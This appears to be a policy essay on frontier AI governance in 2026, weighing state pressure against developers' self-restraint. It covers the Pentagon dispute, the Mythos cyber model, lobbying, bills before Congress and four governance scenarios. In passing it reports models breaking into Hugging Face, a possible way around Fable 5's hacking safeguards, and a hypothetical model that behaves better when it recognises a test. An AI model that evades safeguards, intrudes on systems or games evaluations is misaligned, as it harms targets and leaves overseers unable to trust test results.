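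Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the US had never publicly applied to an American company. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal for classified use (Kahn, 2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that eight companies had signed agreements for "lawful operational use" by May. Anthropic had resisted that standard, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald.

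Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits is the best evidence in the AI record against the dependence claim. In the threat model, a company that keeps a limit while the government punishes it must value the limit at more than its ordinary cost plus the punishment. Fear of regulation can't easily explain the refusal, because the department threatening the company wanted the limits gone. The other companies did what the government wanted, although some may never have wanted such limits.

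The punishment was milder than Hegseth's announcement implied. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, says that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so most customers were unaffected. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic appeal to recruits and customers who share its concerns. Such private benefits would support treating self-governance as a separate axis, but they would also make the refusal less of a sacrifice.

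Anthropic also relied on the courts, which shows that a company's self-restraint can need one part of the state to protect it from another. In August, a federal judge in California found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

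Anthropic resisted pressure to loosen its limits on military use in the same month that it weakened its promise to pause, making the promise depend on what competitors did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* discusses both events and links the weaker promise to growing profit incentives across the industry. A scorer could have rated Anthropic's restraint as getting stronger or weaker that February, depending on which limit they looked at.

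### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners, who used the model to find and fix flaws. OpenAI soon restricted the release of GPT-5.5 Cyber in a similar way, though no law required either company to do so.

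The government mostly reacted afterwards. The treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and White House officials briefly discussed licensing AI models the way the US licenses medicines. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the 2 June executive order to Mythos. The order set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, so CSIS considers the order largely an extension of industry practice.

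Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much harsher step and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. DW reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

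Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer, which went further than the order required, probably because it couldn't check everyone's nationality overnight. Conduct that goes beyond a legal requirement can therefore be a side effect of obeying it rather than voluntary restraint.

Secrecy makes the government's role even harder to judge. In July, the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with developers (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). It finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. If one of them delays a model, an outsider may be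 unable to tell whether it is following its own policy or a request from officials.

### The stalled order and the calls to slow down

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry standards body. In August, the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress on the order had reportedly stopped by the end of the month. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models.

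李, citing The Information, says the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The three companies have since been planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies stayed interested after the order stalled, contrary to what a simple version of the dependence claim predicts. But the White House had asked them to continue and implied that the government might step in later. This is a weak form of state pressure, similar to the bargain that political scientists describe in older industries. The companies' interest predated the draft order, since Hassabis published his proposal in July. However, his plan included federal oversight, so the companies may have been trying to shape a regulator they expected.

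Whether the authority launches will be more informative than the plan. 李 mentions someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that such bodies solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create new institutions just to answer public worry.

On 12 September, the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development. By contrast, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing a joint body before Amodei's public call, so the September statements weren't entirely sudden.

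The president's opinion is a poor measure of total state pressure, though. Gadinis notes that John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, wanted an office that could block a model's release, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new agency was in place. An election was seven weeks away. By the end of September, the White House itself had obtained new voluntary promises on audits and internal controls. Developers who called for restraint that month went against the president's view of the risk, but they still had plenty of reasons to expect regulation.

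### Lobbying on both sides

Under the dependence claim, state pressure causes industry conduct. But developers also put a lot of effort into changing state pressure, and they don't all want the same changes.

The June order almost failed because of lobbying. The White House had invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, Musk and Zuckerberg also pressed for the cancellation, while OpenAI supported the order.

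The disputed process was voluntary. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but some in the industry feared it would turn into licensing anyway. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary measures, which might have been a starting point, had become the most this administration would accept. They also warn that the government will probably overreact if it faces a serious AI cyberattack without an agreed procedure.

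Anthropic has lobbied for regulation, within limits. It endorsed SB 53 before the California legislature passed it. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

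A company can reduce the expected cost of regulation by making a law less likely or milder. Anthropic may sincerely want a law that binds its rivals and also want that law to suit Anthropic. Smaller competitors distrust such motives. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to the AFP report in The Straits Times.

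Lobbying can make private governance look more dependent on the state than it is. Suppose an industry's leaders don't worry about AI risk, so they persuade the government to drop a bill and also neglect their own safety tests. State pressure and private restraint would fall together, but the leaders' attitude would have caused both declines.

### The November elections and the bills before Congress

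Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. On 30 November, weeks after the vote, Anthropic delayed its next training run and OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits.

The order of events fits the dependence claim well. Companies that expected a hostile Congress had good reason to show restraint before it met in January. But Anthropic had announced that month that its models met its threshold for automating research, and it stressed the speed of progress in its own account. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have waited if the election had gone the other way.

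Hashim and colleagues describe the three main proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
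- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If one of these bills passes, it will probably write some of the newest voluntary practices into law. Anthropic began working with embedded outside evaluators before any law required them. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside developers' offices. If it passes, a researcher in 2028 might find it hard to tell what Anthropic would have done without the law.

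### Accidents and new capabilities as a common cause

State pressure and private restraint can also rise together because officials and developers are responding to the same frightening event. This common-cause explanation fits much of 2026. In the spring, Mythos showed how good models had become at hacking. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. In September, two researchers who had recently left leading developers warned publicly that AI could kill huge numbers of people.

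A common cause can produce a strong statistical link between things that don't affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public alarm is high in half of all quarters. The government tightens its rules with probability 0.6 when alarm is high and 0.1 when it is low. Developers tighten theirs with probability 0.7 when alarm is high and 0.2 when it is low. Neither side responds to the other.

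- The government tightens in 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35% of quarters.
- Both tighten in 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 22% of quarters.
- When the government tightens, developers do so 22/35 ≈ 63% of the time.
- When it doesn't, they do so 23/65 ≈ 35% of the time.

Someone who left public alarm out of the analysis would conclude that state pressure nearly doubles the chance of private restraint, although in this example it has no effect. Comparing only the high-alarm quarters would correct the mistake, because developers tighten in 70% of them whatever the government does. Researchers can't do this calculation for frontier AI because there have been too few frightening events, but they can look for other signs.

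Timing is useful evidence when companies act before anyone threatens them. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their hacking models before the June order, while the administration's policy favoured light regulation. This fits a common cause behind both the restrictions and the order better than it fits companies responding to state pressure. A limited release also attracts publicity and saves scarce computing power, so it wasn't necessarily against the companies' interests. Timing is weaker evidence about the safety policies of 2023, because developers already expected regulation when they wrote them.

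Differences between companies under the same law show that something besides the state affects conduct. The Pentagon dispute is the clearest case, and Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is another. But even large differences don't rule out some effect from state pressure, which could make every developer a little more careful and still leave Anthropic far more careful than xAI.

**Conduct where no law applies** is the most useful sign of self-governance, though examples are becoming fewer as voluntary practices become law. Gadinis describes an internal Microsoft review process that has handled more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once rejected real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In the spring of 2026, four developers gave the evaluator METR access to unreleased models for a month. These examples show that companies accept some inconvenience without a specific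 legal duty, but the companies may also have wanted to look responsible before legislators acted.

### What the record supports

State pressure is probably a major reason developers sign pledges and publish documents. The White House organised the first pledges, the Seoul summit gave companies a deadline for their frameworks, and developers updated those frameworks as new legal duties approached. The claim that self-governance depends on state pressure is convincing for this kind of conduct.

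The claim is much less convincing for companies' decisions to limit particular models or uses. Anthropic kept its military limits under pressure to drop them, and it restricted Mythos before the government had a policy on such models. These events don't fit the strict version of the claim, that private governance adds nothing once a planner knows the level of state pressure.

However, most of the counterexamples come from one company, Anthropic. It could be unusual because of its founders, and its restraint could disappear under a new chief executive or tougher competition. If the other developers mostly follow the state, private governance across the industry could still track state pressure quite closely. The best signs that the pattern extends beyond Anthropic are OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.5 Cyber and the three-company plan for a standards authority that doesn't exist yet.

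The common-cause explanation best fits the period from April to September 2026, when companies often acted before the government or despite the president. It fits early 2025 less well, because federal policy changed sharply without a major accident, while companies kept publishing frameworks. It also can't explain why Anthropic and its rivals split over military use.

Nine overlapping episodes can't show how large each effect is. They are also mostly moments when a government acted visibly, so they leave out quieter months when companies may have relaxed or improved their safety work without anyone connecting the change to politics. And since the first pledges, American developers have always faced some threat of regulation from the federal government, the EU or a US state. The record can show that developers sometimes resist or anticipate the state, but not how they would behave without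 any government pressure.

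## Four combinations of state and private governance

Some developers have resisted the government or acted before it did, so state and private governance could diverge in future. Combining two levels of each gives four scenarios, which are easiest to compare by asking the same five questions about each.

| Question | Weak state, strong private | Strong state, weak private | Both strong | Both weak |
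|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous release? | The developer, or a cloud provider or insurer it depends on | A government agency | An agency and the private regulators it licenses | Only the developer, which rarely wants to |
| Who checks the model? | Auditors that the industry hires | Agency staff or state-approved laboratories | Private experts, whom the agency audits | Users, journalists and attackers, after release |
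| What happens to a developer that refuses? | It loses customers, cover or membership | It faces fines or loses the market | It can't sell legally, and partners avoid it | Nothing |
| How does the arrangement fail? | Competition wears it down, or outsiders ignore it | Companies satisfy the wording of the rules, and the regulator misses everything else | Private regulators go easy on the developers that pay them | An accident comes before anyone builds a check |
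| What would show it arriving? | A developer loses a big contract for skipping an audit that no law requires | Agencies hire testers while companies turn safety teams into compliance offices | A private auditor delays a release, and a government suspends a lenient auditor | Bills die and companies drop their policies, and customers don't react |

### Weak state, strong private governance

People who favour this world usually argue that we don't yet know what good AI rules would look like. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that governments should generally avoid using law to pursue goals they can't yet define. The best rules will probably differ between industries, and even between uses within one company, which strengthens Ball's case for private experiments.

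In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a similar case for voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society write together. They argue that such standards beat the realistic alternatives on speed, expertise and reach, not that they are ideal.

On speed, they point to legislation that AI developments overtook. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would serve one purpose, then had to overhaul the draft after ChatGPT appeared. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within months of the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones despite being trained with far less computing power.

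Companies can hire experts whom governments struggle to afford, since private salaries can reach $800,000 for someone with a new doctorate in AI. Developers also see their models' failures first. Published standards can reach further than national laws, because a company anywhere can adopt a standard, while a national law usually applies only within its country.

The law scholar Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, sees companies as policy laboratories. Even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents, so it can compare two safeguards on a large group and switch to the better one without a formal rulemaking. Customers then reward the companies whose rules work. Frazier accepts that this depends on a competitive market, and that a company may hide an experiment that protected the public but hurt its business. Customers must also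 be able to see the harm. A user may notice that a chatbot leaked her address but can't tell whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen.

The first objection is that nobody elected the people who write private rules. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, contrast AI with the steam boilers that used to explode on American riverboats. When the private Franklin Institute developed boiler safety standards in 1836, democratic oversight hardly mattered because everyone wanted the explosions to stop. But AI standards also cover questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as how to measure discrimination by a hiring system. The public can't easily follow the debate either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 to read 14 international AI standards, under a licence that barred them from sharing the text.

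Preventing an engineered pandemic looks more like the boiler case, since almost nobody wants one. But people still disagree about how long to delay a useful model to make a pandemic less likely, and a private body would have to settle that too.

Better procedures would help a little. If civil society groups make up 15% of a standards body, the other 85% can sometimes declare a consensus over their objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants. That would give the public's representatives a veto, though it would probably slow decisions.

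A harder problem is that voluntary rules cannot constrain developers that never joined, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Competition from these outsiders can also drive members away, as it can with industry bodies.

Mueller and Yoo's answer to this problem concedes much of the dependence claim. They describe the threat of public regulation as one of the most powerful forces keeping voluntary standards from weakening, and advise governments to keep that threat credible. They also rely on ordinary liability law, as insurers do. So the most plausible version of this world has no strict AI statute, but still has working courts and a legislature that might pass one. If those disappeared too, private restraint would depend on founders' values, reputation and fear of accidents.

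### What self-regulation can operate

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares how four regimes could oversee AI models while people use them. It lists 20 oversight mechanisms, such as customer identity checks, output filters and off-switches, and rates each one under each regime. A "lever" is a central tool of the regime, and a "supporting" mechanism is useful but secondary. An "irrelevant" mechanism serves no regulatory purpose there, and a "blocked" one needs something the regime can't supply.

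| Regime | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Agreement between countries | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Industry self-regulation | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation is the weakest of the four combinations. The big companies already use most of its 12 supporting mechanisms, so a joint pledge would make these practices a minimum standard for those who sign. Its only lever is keeping models' written reasoning open to monitoring. Companies currently reveal that reasoning in such different ways that a single legal rule would be hard to write, but they could agree on a common approach.

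The three blocked mechanisms are ways for a company to prove what it is running. For example, a developer might promise to answer a hospital's questions with an audited model rather than a cheaper one. A certificate could support that promise, but only if the hospital trusts whoever vouches for the certificate. If the developers vouch for each other, the hospital has little more evidence than the original promise. Ansari concludes that an industry can't supply the independent certifier these mechanisms need if its members are its only standard-setters.

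This conclusion depends partly on how the paper defines self-regulation, as Ansari acknowledges. The definition excludes independent certification bodies, so an industry group with accredited laboratories or outside auditors falls into a different category and could earn better ratings. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI intends to certify independent auditors. If those auditors could fail a founding member in practice, the block might disappear without a new law.

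The strongest regime in the table is also largely private. Cloud companies handle every request to the models they host, so they can identify customers, filter answers and cut off access. Google's cloud platform, for instance, keeps prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain Anthropic models, regardless of Anthropic's own data storage rules. A world with strong private governance might therefore depend more on cloud companies than on developers' promises. But some cloud companies sell their own models, so they would be policing their rivals. Cloud companies also can't control a model that runs on someone's own computer.

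The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and counting levers gives a minor tool the same weight as an off-switch. Still, the table suggests that private governance is much stronger when someone other than the developer holds the controls.

### Strong state, weak private governance

China is the usual example of this world. Hadfield and Clark describe a series of binding rules, beginning with a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms that created a public registry. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their algorithms and carry out security assessments. Private companies must also host a Communist Party organisation, which lets the state see what they are building.

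IAPP's *China's new AI rules* describes China's move from broad principles to more detailed operational requirements for AI agents and human-like chatbots. In April 2026, ten government bodies told companies to set up ethics committees to review their AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These committees exist because the state ordered them, though they look like private governance.

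Chinese developers have done less on their own. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic pledges. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, but it is state-backed. The three Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index received some of the index's lowest grades for safety frameworks.

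Interviews support this. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit to China's main AI conference that July. Graylin found that leading developers generally treated safety as a compliance obligation, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people argued that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving developers less computing power for testing. That may be true, but anyone who wanted the restrictions lifted would also have a reason to say it to an American visitor.

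One danger in this world is that companies will comply only on paper. A Chinese technical standard requires developers to build a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. The developer writes the questions, so it can train the model on similar ones. Even a model that passes without such training may be unsafe. If it answers 5% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has a 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51% chance of getting an answer. A company that only wants its licence can stop at 95%, while a careful one would still worry about repeated attempts.

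Regulators may also lack inside knowledge. Suppose the law requires testing whether a model will help with biological weapons, and an engineer notices that the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. If no rule covers this and the company has no safety culture of its own, the engineer has nobody to tell. Placing a party official in the building isn't enough to solve the problem, since the official may not understand what the engineer has seen. Wealthy democracies have had similar trouble. Hadfield and Clark note that before the 737 MAX crashes, the American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own complex systems and had far too little money to oversee that work.

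The state may also want to use AI in dangerous ways itself. The forum post *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that China has no independent regulator able to enforce rules against powerful state actors and the businesses they support. Graylin says DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. The problem also exists in the United States, where the Pentagon wanted looser limits on military AI and Anthropic refused. With a strong state and weak private governance, no company would have refused.

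### Where China fits badly

The Chinese state is strongest on political content. Graylin's contacts said that regulators mainly understood safety as security and control of information. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how the Chinese model Kimi K3 avoided answering when asked what happened in China on 4 June 1989.

Chinese law covers catastrophic risks much less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the internet regulator has not rushed to add binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and works through standards and frameworks instead. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control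 as a medium-to-low priority. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) recommends that China require frontier safety policies and tests for catastrophic risk, which suggests that existing laws do not cover them.

A planner worried about chatbots spreading banned opinions should place China firmly in the strong-state world, but one worried about engineered pandemics would, at least until recently, have put it closer to the world where state and private governance are both weak.

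China also has some private governance. China Daily mentions that an industry alliance coordinated voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. Companies can also submit models for safety assessments that lead to a certificate and published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Over two months in the autumn of 2026, the Chinese state and Chinese AI companies both acted on AI safety. The briefings in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report that the AI regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks and that a new version of the national safety framework appeared. In the same period, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance created a safety department, and Kimi's developer restricted help with cyberattacks. The companies may have been following the regulator, or both may have been reacting to more capable models. China already has tools that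 a stricter regime could use. *AI Policy in China*, a presentation published by FAR.AI, points out that regulators could redirect the registry and self-assessments towards frontier risks.

Mistral is a smaller but clearer example. The French company operates under the EU's AI Act but apparently had no safety framework in June 2026, although the EU couldn't yet enforce the relevant rules.

### Both strong: regulatory markets

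In the simplest version of this world, laws are strict and companies do more than the law requires. The American nuclear industry comes fairly close, because it has both a powerful public regulator and its own inspectors.

Hadfield and Clark propose a more integrated scheme, which they call a regulatory market. They first circulated the idea in 2019 and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), when Hadfield had a post at OpenAI and Clark was at Anthropic, which he co-founded, so both had ties to companies that the scheme would regulate. According to the 2026 version, the scheme should make up for governments' lack of the technical skill to write detailed AI rules and companies' lack of the democratic authority to decide what the rules should achieve.

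Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example:

1. The government sets an outcome. Here, it wants high confidence that a frontier model doesn't make it easier for non-state attackers to produce biological toxins.
2. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
3. An expert group examines the testing companies' methods and licenses those that can achieve the outcome.
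4. Developers choose a testing company, pay it, and can switch to another. The testing companies compete on cost and efficiency, but they all have to meet the government's standard.
5. The government keeps checking the results, for instance by attacking models that a testing company has passed. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or withdraw it.

The government decides what counts as safe enough, and private experts work out how to meet that standard. Competition should also attract investment in better testing tools, which Hadfield and Clark doubt public agencies would build. One testing company could hold licences in several countries, so a developer might satisfy Canada and Japan with the same set of tests even if the two countries had no treaty.

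Frontier AI may have too few developers for this to work well. If five developers each pay $20 million a year and five testing companies share the business equally, each testing company depends on one customer for its entire income and could go out of business if it fails that customer's model. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition might fail in a market with only two or three developers. They also cite as a warning the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which had no formal government oversight and little legal liability for their mistakes. They write that their model "cannot fix a lack of political will" to regulate.

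Private governance depends on state governance. Suppose a testing company could win $4 million a year in extra business by being lenient, but losing its licence would cost it $40 million. Leniency is profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 10%. If government auditors keep that chance at 15%, the company stays strict. If budget cuts lower it to 7%, the expected loss is only $2.8 million, and the company has a reason to be lenient. Private testing then becomes weaker, even though the law hasn't changed and developers are no more reckless.

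This makes the two axes hard to separate. A licensed testing company is private and chooses its own methods, but developers hire it because the law requires them to. The required tests should count as state governance, as other legal duties do. Private governance might add to them, since testing companies might look for dangers that the government hasn't named, and developers might keep hiring them if the law lapsed. Hadfield and Clark hope that the profit motive will lead private regulators to notice problems that officials and developers would prefer not to see.

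### Both weak

In the remaining world, a developer holds back a model only when releasing it would be bad for business. Nobody outside the company tests models before release, and the public learns about their dangers from accidents.

A world full of strong promises that nobody keeps is just as unrestrained, so a planner should score it as weak too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) warns about frameworks with weak enforcement, which could lead to this world. The two worlds could change differently. Broken promises can delay a law by reassuring voters and legislators, but they also leave a written record that employees, journalists and regulators can use against the company.

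A company that will keep its safety promises and one that won't may publish documents that look identical. It is hard to tell them apart until keeping the promises would hurt their business. For example, when a model crosses a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready, the first company delays the release, while the second rewrites the threshold.

### One policy choice in all four worlds

Suppose a government has the money and attention either to fund a public body that tests frontier models or to give legal protection to companies that share safety information, but not both.

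The protection would work roughly as incident reporting does in aviation. Ansari concludes from that system that reporting should be separate from liability, and that investigators should be separate from both operators and regulators. An AI company that reported a near miss would know that nobody could use the report against it in court. Frazier describes a similar bargain in regulatory sandboxes, where companies share more information with the government in return for lighter legal consequences.

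A testing body is most useful when developers don't test properly themselves. Legal protection is most useful for developers that already test well, because careless companies have little to share and may instead use the protection to shield embarrassing evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testing body costs 10 units. Under a weak state, as in the earlier laboratory example, it prevents 30 units of harm if developers are careless and 4 if they are careful. Under a strong state, it prevents 40 and 12, because an agency can act on what it finds. Legal protection weakens lawsuits, a loss of 2 units when developers are careful and 6 when they are careless. If developers are careful, legal protection prevents 16 units of harm under a weak state and 14 under a strong one, where the law already forces some disclosure. If they are careless, it prevents 2 units under a weak state and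 5 under a strong one.

| World | Testing body | Legal protection | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state, strong private | 12 − 10 = 2 | 14 − 2 = 12 | Legal protection |
| Strong state, weak private | 40 − 10 = 30 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Testing body |
| Weak state, strong private | 4 − 10 = −6 | 16 − 2 = 14 | Legal protection |
| Weak state, weak private | 30 − 10 = 20 | 2 − 6 = −4 | Testing body |

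The better choice depends only on private governance. A planner who used only a state axis would get both mixed worlds wrong. Suppose, as in Case A, that developers are careful in 80% of strong-state worlds and 30% of weak-state ones. That planner would choose legal protection under a strong state (9.4 units on average, against 7.6 for the testing body) and the testing body under a weak one (12.2, against 1.4 for legal protection). Knowing whether developers were careful would add about 6 units on average under either kind of state.

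The result depends on some of these assumptions. The testing body might find serious problems that even careful developers miss. But under a weak state, it would have to prevent more than 24 units of harm in those developers' models, instead of 4, to be better than legal protection.

Narrower protection, covering only the report, would still let victims sue over the accident using other evidence. The harm it would do when developers are careless might then fall from 6 units to 1. Protection would be slightly worthwhile in every world, but the testing body would still be the better choice in worlds with careless developers.

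Access to models matters more, because under a weak state a careless developer could refuse to let the public body test its model before release. If the body could test only models already on sale, and so prevented only 8 units of harm, it would no longer be worth its cost. The government would first need to pass a law giving the body access, so the strength of the state would change the answer after all.

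A government that doesn't know which weak-state world it is in could offer narrow protection first and see who uses it. If developers send in detailed reports of their own failures, they are probably looking for problems. If outsiders keep finding failures that no developer has reported, there is a much stronger case for a public testing body and a law giving it access.
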